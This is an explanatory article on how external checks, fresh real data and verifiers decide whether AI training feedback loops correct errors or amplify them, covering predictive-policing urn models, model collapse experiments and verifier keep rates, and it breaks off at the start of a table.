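# Verification and amplification: how external checks decide whether an AI feedback loop corrects errors or compounds them

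## Feedback loops in AI training, and how to trace what enters from outside

A feedback loop in AI training occurs when a system's outputs affect the data that it or its successor later learns from. Some loops are deliberate. For example, a lab may have a model solve thousands of mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the model on them. Other loops are accidental, as when a chatbot's answers end up on web pages that a developer later scrapes to train the next chatbot. Both kinds can reduce errors over time or entrench them, depending largely on what information enters the loop from outside.

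### Models, checks and rounds

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and most current models learn how to do this from data. During *training*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that its outputs fit the examples better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns from a very large body of text, images or audio. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the model with additional, usually narrower data. *Reinforcement learning* uses scores instead of examples to imitate. A person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the score comes from a program or an answer key that can judge correctness, as it often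 can in mathematics and coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Suppose a model learns arithmetic from its own work. The model, called the *generator*, writes answers to a list of sums. These answers are *synthetic data*, meaning training data that a model produced. A *check*, or verifier, then accepts, rejects or scores each answer. The check may be a program, a person or another model. The generator then trains on the answers that passed. One pass through generating, checking and retraining is a *round*. Some loops leave out the checking.

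A calculator that checks a generator's sums is an *external check*, because it adds information about correctness that the generator's answers do not contain. It supplies *ground truth*, which is the correct answer, or a procedure that settles correctness, established independently of the generator. Asking the generator to check its own sum may add no such information. *Independent data*, such as new measurements or text that people wrote, also comes from outside, but it meets a looser standard than ground truth. It can be wrong, as long as its errors did not come from the generator.

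### Gain: when errors shrink and when they grow

One line of arithmetic is enough to separate a loop that learns from a loop that amplifies:

next error = gain × present error + new error

The error can be a percentage of wrong answers or the distance of an estimate from the truth. The *gain* is the fraction of the present error that carries over into the next round, and the new error is what the round itself adds, for instance through noise in training. In a loop that learns, errors shrink from round to round. *Amplification* is the opposite, the growth of an error's share or size from one round to the next. Starting from 10, the error changes over five rounds as follows.

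| Round | Gain 0.5, no new error | Gain 1.2, no new error | Gain 0.5, new error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 17.28 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 20.74 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 24.88 | 2.25 |

With no new error, the error after *t* rounds is the starting error times the gain to the power *t*, so it shrinks if the gain is below 1 and grows if the gain is above 1. The last column, which adds new error each round, is closer to most real loops. The error falls quickly at first, then settles at a floor equal to the new error divided by (1 − gain), here 1/0.5 = 2. A loop that started at an error of 1 would get worse, rising towards 2.

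The recursion is a simplification, because a real gain changes as the loop runs. A gain of 1.2, for example, cannot last, because the share of wrong answers cannot exceed 100%. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, using terms from control engineering. A reinforcing loop magnifies the effect of its inputs, and a balancing loop dampens it. Saturation can make even a reinforcing loop settle, so they prefer to ask whether a system settles and whether the state it settles in is desirable.

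Their simulations of a recommendation service include a loop of each kind. In one, the service began by underestimating one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept updating its estimate of each user's interests from their clicks, which gave it new evidence about the people it had misjudged, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. In the other, users who got no recommendation left the platform, so the service got no more evidence about them. Newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current size, and the less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

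### A deployed case: patrols and crime records

Police departments in the United States used a program called PredPol to decide where to patrol. It modeled crime somewhat like earthquakes. Each recorded incident temporarily raised the expected crime rate nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The Los Angeles police and dozens of other departments received its predictions, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that it was closing and that its customers were moving to the firm SoundThinking.

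Predictive policing can create a feedback loop. Officers go where the program predicts crime and record only what they find there, and the next forecast draws on their records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this loop to a model simple enough to solve.

In this model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts that share a single police officer. The proportion of red balls represents the department's current estimate of the red district's share of crime. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The aim is for each district to receive police in proportion to its crime. The model assumes that a visiting officer finds crime at exactly the true rate, an assumption that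 favours the program.

Suppose two districts have equal crime rates, and an urn of red and black balls represents the records that decide where an officer patrols, with one colour for each district. The long-run proportion of red is random, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split of patrols is equally likely in the long run, from nearly all in one district to nearly all in the other. A few lucky finds in the first weeks send the officer back to the same district, where more finds follow, and no data arrives from the neglected district to correct the impression. A long history of records makes the split more predictable, but keeps it close to whatever imbalance those records had.

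Unequal crime rates give a worse result. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The right split is 47.6% to 52.4%. While the urn is even, 52.4% of new balls are B's, which tips the urn towards B. The officer then visits B more often, so B's share of new balls rises further. At every mixture, the odds that a new ball belongs to B are 1.1 times the odds already in the urn. B's proportion therefore keeps rising and, with probability 1, approaches 100%. If the department kept only the newest large batch of records each time, this would be the gain recursion with a gain of 1.1 applied to the odds, and even odds would become about 117 to 1 after fifty rounds. The urn changes more slowly because it keeps its old balls.

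Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California, taken from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two districts with the most recorded drug incidents began with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first district should get 56.7% of patrols. When officers' discoveries were the only input, that district ended up with all the patrols.

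Police do not learn of crime only from patrols, of course. Residents phone in, and their calls arrive whether or not an officer is nearby, which makes them outside information in just the sense that matters here. To see how far they help, write *x* for district A's proportion of the balls, λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> for the true crime rates, and *w* for the weight on residents' reports, with 1 − *w* on officers' discoveries. Expected additions per day are then:

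- for A: (1 − *w*)·*x*·λ<sub>A</sub> + *w*·λ<sub>A</sub>
- for B: (1 − *w*)·(1 − *x*)·λ<sub>B</sub> + *w*·λ<sub>B</sub>

The urn settles where A's share of the additions equals *x*. With equal weights, the Oakland pair settles at 59.9%, compared with the true 56.7%. Even a weight of one tenth on reports keeps the figure at about 78%, well short of a complete takeover. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, but the reduction in their own urn is large.

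It assumes, however, that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. For burglary, then, discoveries by patrols probably cause little distortion. But the same paper describes racially mixed communities that are less willing to report crime, and police who tend to reject complaints from white working-class people, so calls from residents can break the feedback loop and still carry their own bias.

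Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new data. If officers spend 90% of their time in district A and 10% in B, and the two have equal crime, officers will record nine times as many crimes in A. The department therefore discards 90% of what officers discover in A and 10% of what they discover in B. Out of every 100 discoveries, it keeps 90 × 0.1 = 9 from A and 10 × 0.9 = 9 from B, so the records match the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians make an equivalent correction by weighting each response by the inverse of the person's chance of being sampled. The method works because the number of discoveries is the number of visits times the crime rate, and the department knows the number of visits. In simulation, the corrected urn converged to the true shares, while PredPol's algorithm, with its inputs filtered the same way, fluctuated around them. Residents' reports need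 no such filtering, because patrols did not determine which reports arrived.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the effects on real policing are much less clear. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions that randomly assigned officers each day a patrol map from either the algorithm or a human analyst. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests. They also noted that the system used burglaries and car thefts, mostly reported by the public, and no arrest data. The trial is fair evidence against an immediate effect but weak evidence about a loop, because both kinds of map were used in the same streets. A slow drift in the records would have affected both and left no difference to find. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human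 Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replies to critics of the Oakland simulation. It concedes that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, but argues that any police record reflects uneven documentation, whoever made the report.

In a later study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of crime in Baltimore. In some runs, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported by the public. Bias built up both under PredPol's method and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where crime has been dense. PredPol's method was fairer on average over the period but amplified bias faster, and in some settings the drift was towards over-patrolling White neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias that such a loop amplifies therefore depends on the records and the crime pattern.

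### Tracing what enters from outside

An officer's discovery is a real observation that no program made up, and yet the program chose where the officer would look. An inventory that simply labels data "real" or "synthetic" would miss this. A more useful trace has three steps:

1. List everything that returns to training.
2. For each item, ask who or what could contradict it.
3. Mark where outside information enters: in the questions, the labels, the tests or the selection of what to keep.

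For the first step, Pagan and colleagues provide a test, which is to ask whether a record would have entered the data if the system had decided differently. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, so its decisions shape its data. If records arrive regardless of the decision, no feedback loop runs through that channel, however often the developer retrains the model.

The second step differs for each kind of material. Nothing contradicts the model's own answers unless someone arranges a check. Training on them unchecked, round after round, risks *model collapse*, in which the models deteriorate. AI companies therefore tend to run tests on synthetic data or have people filter it, as Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* describes. User ratings do come from outside, but users can only correct what they are able to judge, and they may prefer a flattering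 answer to a correct one. Labels from another model add outside information only to the extent that the other model learned from something the generator did not. If both learned from the same web pages, or one learned from the other, they may agree on the same mistake.

Scraped web text is harder to classify because it mixes human writing with model output, usually without labels. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photographs of women in a hospital, where nothing visible distinguishes doctors from nurses. Two thirds of the human-written tags are "nurse", so a classifier that always picks the most likely tag labels every new photograph "nurse". Users post those tags, and "nurse" then makes up more than two thirds of the tags in the next scrape. A model that assigned tags in the original proportion would preserve that proportion.

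They also derive an upper bound on the total shift in bias. If each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with the model's labels, and one training run shifts the bias by at most δ, whatever data it starts from, then the total shift never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. The gain recursion gives the same bound when the gain is *k*/(*m* + *k*), the model's share of the new data, and each round adds a new error of δ. The bound is 2δ with one model label per human label, and 10δ with nine. Using the formula requires knowing the ratio of human to model labels, so it matters whether anyone can still identify the model's output. Google researchers had already begun watermarking their translation system's output because they worried about training on it later.

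The third step is easiest to see in a simple pipeline. A developer takes 5,000 mathematics exam questions with an answer key. The model writes eight solutions to each. A program compares the last line of each solution with the key, and the solutions that match become fine-tuning data for the next round.

| Part of the round | Where it comes from | What could contradict it | Outside information? |
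|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exam papers | A teacher who spots a faulty question | Yes |
| Solutions | The generator | The key, but only on the last line | No |
| Labels (the key) | Examiners | A second examiner, or a recalculation | Yes |
| Test (the comparison) | The developer's program | Spot checks by hand | Yes, by way of the key |
| Selection | The result of the test, given what the generator produced | A look at the rejected solutions | In part |

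In the second row, nothing checks the steps between the question and the last line, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning passes and returns to training with its errors. Selection also has the patrol problem. Questions that the model never solves add nothing to the new data, while easy ones may add eight solutions each, so the training set shifts towards what the model can already do. The developer knows how many solutions each question contributed and can cap or reweight them. But reweighting cannot produce data on a question the model never solved, just as the police correction cannot work for a district that no officer visits.

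Changing one part shows how much it contributed. If the model's most frequent answer replaces the examiners' key, the labels and the test both come from the model, and only the questions still bring in outside information. If the model also writes the questions, every row traces back to the model, and the loop can draw only on what the model's original training contained.

Outside information can also enter through selection alone. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues had a small language model summarise news articles and retrained it for fifteen rounds on its own summaries, keeping the top 12.5% by a score that counts words shared with a reference summary. The reference summaries were used in those rounds only to select which of its own summaries the model trained on, and its summaries still improved by that score.

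In a simpler setting, where a model estimates the parameters of a straight-line relationship, they proved that such a loop ends up at the check's estimate of those parameters. If that estimate is off by 2 and each round closes half of the remaining distance to it, the error runs 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, as in the last column of the gain table. The check adds the new error of 1 in each round.

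## Keep independent data: what happens to a loop with no check

Without a check, a generator retrains on whatever it produced. A finite set of outputs never exactly matches the distribution it came from, and the next model trains only on that set. Any single round may do no visible damage, but the small mismatches accumulate from round to round unless independent data corrects them.

### How refitting loses information

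The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance measures spread. In each round, a program draws 100 numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. The usual fit is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the curve under which those 100 numbers are most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That figure runs slightly low, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. For *M* numbers, the expected estimate is (*M* − 1)/*M* times the true variance, which is 0.99 times for 100 numbers. The shortfall compounds:

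expected variance after *t* rounds = 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>

About 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

The curve collapses even when the variance estimate is unbiased. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 forever. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) and *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) both prove that, with a fixed sample size, the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

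The average variance can differ from the typical outcome because the errors multiply. A 10% rise in variance followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. After 100 rounds with the corrected estimate, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance, while a few runs with very large variances hold the average at 1. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, a typical run keeps about 13%. The average over many runs can therefore be much higher than the variance of the one model a developer will use. Each run's mean also drifts, since nothing pulls it back to 0.

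In a loop that copies frequencies, rare things disappear first. Suppose a sample holds 100 words. A word that makes up 10% of the language is almost never missing from the sample. A word at 1% is missing with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 37%, and a word at 0.1% with probability 90%. A model that copies the sample's frequencies gives a missing word a probability of zero, so no later round can bring it back. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that eventually only one word remains, and that each word's chance of being the one left equals its starting share. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

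Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million numbers a round, the Gaussian loses only about 0.01% of its expected variance in 100 rounds. But no fixed sample size stops the decline, and the sample may have to grow quickly to stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyzes a case where each fit also adds a small bias, inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. In that case, the sample must grow faster than the square of the round number, so by round ten it must be more than 100 times its original size.

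### A language model retrained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

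They scored each model by its perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. In one set of runs, the later models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with no original text. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. In the other set, each round included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These runs also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the kept data may not account for the whole difference.

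The text itself deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but relevant paragraph on Revival architecture. By round five the continuation was a list of languages, and by round nine it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be the whole problem, so they penalised it, but perplexity doubled compared with the original runs. Over the rounds, a growing share of the text consisted of sequences that the first model rated as highly probable. A smaller share consisted of sequences it would almost never have produced, which were errors accumulated by later models.

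### Why feeding back the likeliest output amplifies bias

Shumailov and colleagues generated their text by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial continuations at every step and returns the most probable one at the end. This probably made the collapse worse, because beam search favors likely text, just as the photo tagger labels every ambiguous hospital photograph "nurse".

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the proportions in their training data to within a small error δ, whatever those proportions are. A model that has learned the probabilities well meets this condition if it samples from them, but may not if it always gives its most probable answer.

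Taori and Hashimoto compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which had to complete sentences from the web. The loop began with 20,000 human-written examples and added 5,000 a round, 4,000 of them completed by the model. Some runs used beam search, and others used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Repetitive output tended to be full of quotation marks, so they counted those. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search figure exceeded their theoretical bound, which assumes calibration.

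Amplification can make a model look better. Under beam search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the human text was toxic. A developer who tracked only toxicity would have mistaken this distortion for an improvement.

The size of the initial miscalibration strongly affects how much the bias grows. In one image-labelling task, people labelled 70% of the subjects in a group of mostly female activities as female. The first model labelled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In mostly male activities, the male share grew. In an easier task, where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied four fifths of the new labels.

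Sampling removes the systematic push towards the majority, but the random losses seen with the Gaussian remain. Alemohammad and colleagues found a trade-off between quality and variety in image generators. When they sampled faithfully, both declined. Sampling closer to the most typical images preserved quality but made variety disappear faster.

### Replace the old data or add to it

In the Gaussian and word-frequency loops, which collapse completely, each round's data replaces the previous round's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the developer instead adds each round's synthetic data to the original data and all earlier batches.

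They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose there are *d* inputs, *T* data points per batch, and random noise of variance σ² in the labels. The first model, fitted to real data, has an expected squared error of

*E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, every refit keeps the previous error and adds another *E*, so the error after *n* fits is *nE*. In the gain recursion, the gain is 1 and the new error is *E*. If the batches accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much, so it adds only *E*/*i*² to the squared error. The total is *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.645*E*.

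A third arrangement shows that the larger dataset does not explain this. Here the developer discards the old data but has the latest model generate *i* batches for the *i*th fit, so the dataset is as large as under accumulation. The table gives the error in multiples of *E*.

| Number of fits | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
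| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

Language models followed the same order. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and measured the loss on held-out stories (the logarithm of perplexity). Their smallest model, with 9 million weights, started at 1.82. By the fourth model in the series the loss was 2.39 with replacement, 2.18 with growing replacement and 1.74 with accumulation. By the tenth, replacement had reached 2.91. The temperature setting, which controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens, made a large difference here. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 when generating the stories took the tenth model's loss to 9.85, which fits Taori and Hashimoto's account. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was independent only of the models in the loop.)

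Accumulation worked less well for images. The error held steady in a model of molecular shapes but kept rising in a model trained on photographs of faces, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces it generated still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories became less common.

The guarantee also depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that, for maximum-likelihood estimation under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero. It also proves that without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original data stays in the training set.

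### Fixed real data and fresh real data

Alemohammad and colleagues compared three feedback loops for image generators. Each round, one trained only on synthetic images, one also used the same fixed set of real images, and one also used newly collected real images. The all-synthetic loop amplified faint cross-hatched marks on generated faces until they were obvious. The fixed set of real images slowed the decline in quality and variety, but Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that such a set could not prevent it. With enough fresh real images, neither declined over the rounds, and the loop's end state did not depend on its starting point.

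Gerstgrasser and colleagues dispute the middle result. They think the published curves for accumulating data level off at a fairly low error, which would make the delay permanent. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Bertrand and colleagues also found that a loop with a fixed real set need not collapse if the synthetic share is low enough. The case for fresh data holds either way, because a fixed set has its own gaps and chance quirks, which reusing it cannot reveal.

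Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, 2026) found that a single outside data point in every round can prevent total collapse in exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models. Their formula for where such a loop settles is easiest to interpret for a coin.

Suppose the model is only an estimate of a coin's chance of heads. Each round it produces a large number of simulated tosses, the developer adds *m* real ones, and the model refits to them all. With no real tosses, the estimate ends up at all heads or all tails. With *m* real tosses a round, the formula gives the estimate a beta distribution with parameters 2*mq* and 2*m*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true chance of heads. For a fair coin and one real toss a round, both parameters equal 1. The estimate then avoids collapse but is useless, because it wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1 and spends equal time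 everywhere, much like the police urn that started with one ball of each colour.

More real tosses make the estimate more accurate. With *m* real tosses a round, its variance is *q*(1 − *q*)/(2*m* + 1), the same as from a single fit to 2*m* + 1 real tosses. With 50 real tosses a round, the estimate typically lies within about 5 percentage points of the truth. The variance does not depend on the number of simulated tosses. A million of them per round would make the estimate move more slowly, but would not make it more accurate in the long run.

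King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but Jangjoo and colleagues say in the paper that the effect depends on the model and on the outside data. For example, reusing one real toss that came up heads would drive the coin model to all heads. They also found that a prior, an assumption built into the fitting procedure, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data, but it failed in their model of random counts. King's College London mentions similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and leaves larger networks for future tests.

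Another approach changes how the model learns from synthetic text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) observes that models are more confident about text they generated than about text they have not seen. Ordinary training assigns each token a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Truncated cross-entropy, the paper's new rule, sets this penalty to zero when *p* is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token predicted at 0.95 has no effect on training, while one predicted at 0.2 counts in full. Less predictable text therefore has more influence, which helps preserve rare cases.

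*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that models trained with this rule tolerated 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026). The delay is useful, but the rule adds no information about the world and does not distinguish confident errors from confident truths. It also skips predictable passages that people wrote.

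### The dispute over what "collapse" means

Researchers disagree sharply about how serious collapse is, partly because they use the word to mean several things. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of it.

| Work | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare cases vanish, then the output stops resembling the original data |
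| Alemohammad and colleagues | The expected distance from real data grows over the rounds |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Test error grows without limit |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | The model can represent only a few possibilities |

Whether a loop has collapsed depends on the definition. The face generator that stopped producing faces with glasses had begun to collapse by Shumailov's definition, but might never collapse by Gerstgrasser's.

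Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues take the most pessimistic view, arguing in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that a synthetic share as small as 1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A simple average shows how that could happen. Suppose 1% of the labels come from a model whose answers are 10 units too high. Those errors raise the overall average by 0.1 units, however many labels there are. More data averages out random error but doesn't reduce this bias. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* likewise reports that collapse persists at scale and is highly sensitive to even minimal synthetic fractions, and *Epistemic diversity* cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse.

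Rylan Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues take the opposite side in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). In the loop that copies word frequencies, total collapse means that only one word remains. The expected number of rounds until then is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. For *N* equally common words and a sample of size *D*, that product is *D* × log *N*. With a trillion samples and 100,000 words, collapse would take roughly ten trillion rounds. They conclude that, on this model, total collapse poses "virtually no present threat".

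That seems right about total collapse, but it doesn't address Dohmatob's worry. Biased labels do harm in the first round, and so does the loss of rare cases, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge when they note that one might care more about how quickly the tails disappear. A phrase expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, even if the sample has a trillion entries. For a developer who keeps the old data, the realistic danger is a model that works well on common cases but gets steadily worse on unusual ones, or one that stops benefiting from new data.

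In the example above, the error behind the 1% result is only a hundredth of the synthetic labels' own error. It sets a floor on the model's error, and whether that floor matters depends on how accurate the model has to be and how wrong the synthetic labels are.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Developers who scrape the web can no longer freely choose how much of their data is synthetic. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages that the Common Crawl archive had collected in July 2026, and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. But much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

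The second figure matters more for the next round of training, but it is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which ran the study, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. In a separate study using the Internet Archive, Dolezal and colleagues also estimated 35% for newly published websites. The share varied by type of site in early 2026, from about 9% on .com addresses to 5% on .org and 1% on .edu and .gov.

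If a model wrote 35% of all new text and people wrote the rest, Taori and Hashimoto's bound would limit the total shift in bias to 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times the shift from one training run. By that measure the web is still a mild feedback loop. The comparison is rough because many different models write web text and people edit or select some of it. The .com share has also doubled since mid-2024.

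Detectors cannot tell AI-written pages from human ones reliably enough for a developer to stop keeping records. The main study's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. Pew also ran a stronger commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages, and the two agreed on 96%, a figure raised by the many human-written pages that are easy to agree on. Pew's measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Together, the two figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. That is good enough for estimating a trend but poor for deciding which documents to trust.

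### How much real data to keep, and what to record

The simplest decision is to keep all the original data and never let synthetic data replace it. Storage costs little compared with retraining, and every result above supports keeping the data. How much fresh data to add is harder to say. Shumailov's 10% limited the damage in one small experiment, but no single percentage suits every loop.

The theory suggests that random drift depends on the number of fresh data points per round, as with the coin. In that model, a developer who wants the accuracy of 10,000 real examples needs about 5,000 fresh ones a round, regardless of the amount of synthetic data. Systematic bias depends instead on the share of real data, because Taori and Hashimoto's bound depends on the ratio of human to model labels. Doubling the synthetic data while holding the real data constant therefore doesn't affect random drift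 but makes systematic bias worse.

Rare cases need to be counted separately because a random sample can easily miss them. If a disease appears in one medical record in 10,000, a random batch of 1,000 fresh records will include it in only about one round in ten. The developer has to collect such cases deliberately and then weight them so that the model does not overestimate how common the disease is.

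None of this is possible unless the developer knows where each item came from. A useful record, made when the item enters the dataset, would include:

- its source and the date of collection
- the model and version that wrote or edited it, if any
- the sampling method and temperature
- the data on which that model trained
- any check the item passed.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a reason for the fourth entry, which may look excessive. In networks of models that train on one another's outputs, whether a model collapses depends on whether its data trace back, through any number of intermediaries, to an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain sound if that data came from a model with stable sources, so the label "synthetic" alone would not distinguish stable sources from unstable ones. For web text with no record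 of its sources, a snapshot from before late 2022 is the safest substitute, though it will not cover later events.

Even a loop that accumulates data may gain nothing from its own output. In the regression example, the first model, trained on the real data alone, had an error of *E*. Every later model is worse, and accumulation only keeps the error below 1.645*E*.

In the language-model experiments, the loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74 under accumulation, but accumulation also gave each new model more training. In a version with a fifth of the stories, the loss fell from 2.56 for the first model to 2.28 for the fourth, which had made one pass through the original stories and three synthetic batches. Three passes through the original stories alone lowered the loss to 1.99, so adding synthetic stories helped less than repeating the original ones.

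A loop can do better than its original data allows only if it gets information that the data did not contain. Fresh real data is one source. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) lists two others that earlier researchers have used to prevent decline: outside guidance while the model generates, and a verifier that selects which outputs to keep.

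## Calculate whether a check shrinks the share of errors

A check that selects which outputs to keep can err by rejecting a correct output or keeping a wrong one. Its two keep rates are φ (phi), the probability that it keeps a correct output, and ψ (psi), the probability that it keeps a wrong one. A perfect check has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. A check that accepts everything has both rates at 1, and a coin toss has both at 0.5.

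### The odds rule

If a share *p* of the generator's outputs are wrong, the check keeps *p*ψ wrong outputs and (1 − *p*)φ correct ones, as fractions of everything generated. Dividing wrong by correct gives the odds of error, the number of wrong outputs for each correct one:

odds of error after the check = odds of error before the check × ψ/φ

So the share of errors falls whenever ψ is below φ, and the ratio of the two determines how far it falls. A check that discards half the correct outputs can still be excellent if it keeps very few wrong ones, though the developer must generate more outputs to fill the dataset.

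Suppose a developer has trusted labels for 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct and 300 wrong. The check keeps 665 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.20. This multiplies the odds of error by ψ/φ, or 0.21, taking them from 0.43 (300/700) to 0.09 (60/665). Errors fall from 30% of the data to 8.3%. If the next model makes errors in exactly the proportion it trained on, and the check works equally well on its outputs, a second round multiplies the odds by 0.21 again and reduces the share of errors to 1.9%.

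Each round therefore multiplies the odds of error by ψ/φ, which is the loop's gain. When errors are rare, odds and shares are nearly the same, so the earlier formula for the floor still applies. If each retraining adds two percentage points of new error and the gain is 0.21, the share of errors in the data settles at about 2/(1 − 0.21), or 2.5%.

Real checks vary widely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measures several on the outputs of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For each check, it reports the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of kept outputs that are still wrong. The odds rule then gives the share of outputs that were wrong before the check.

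| Problems and check | φ | ψ | Wrong before the check | Wrong among kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
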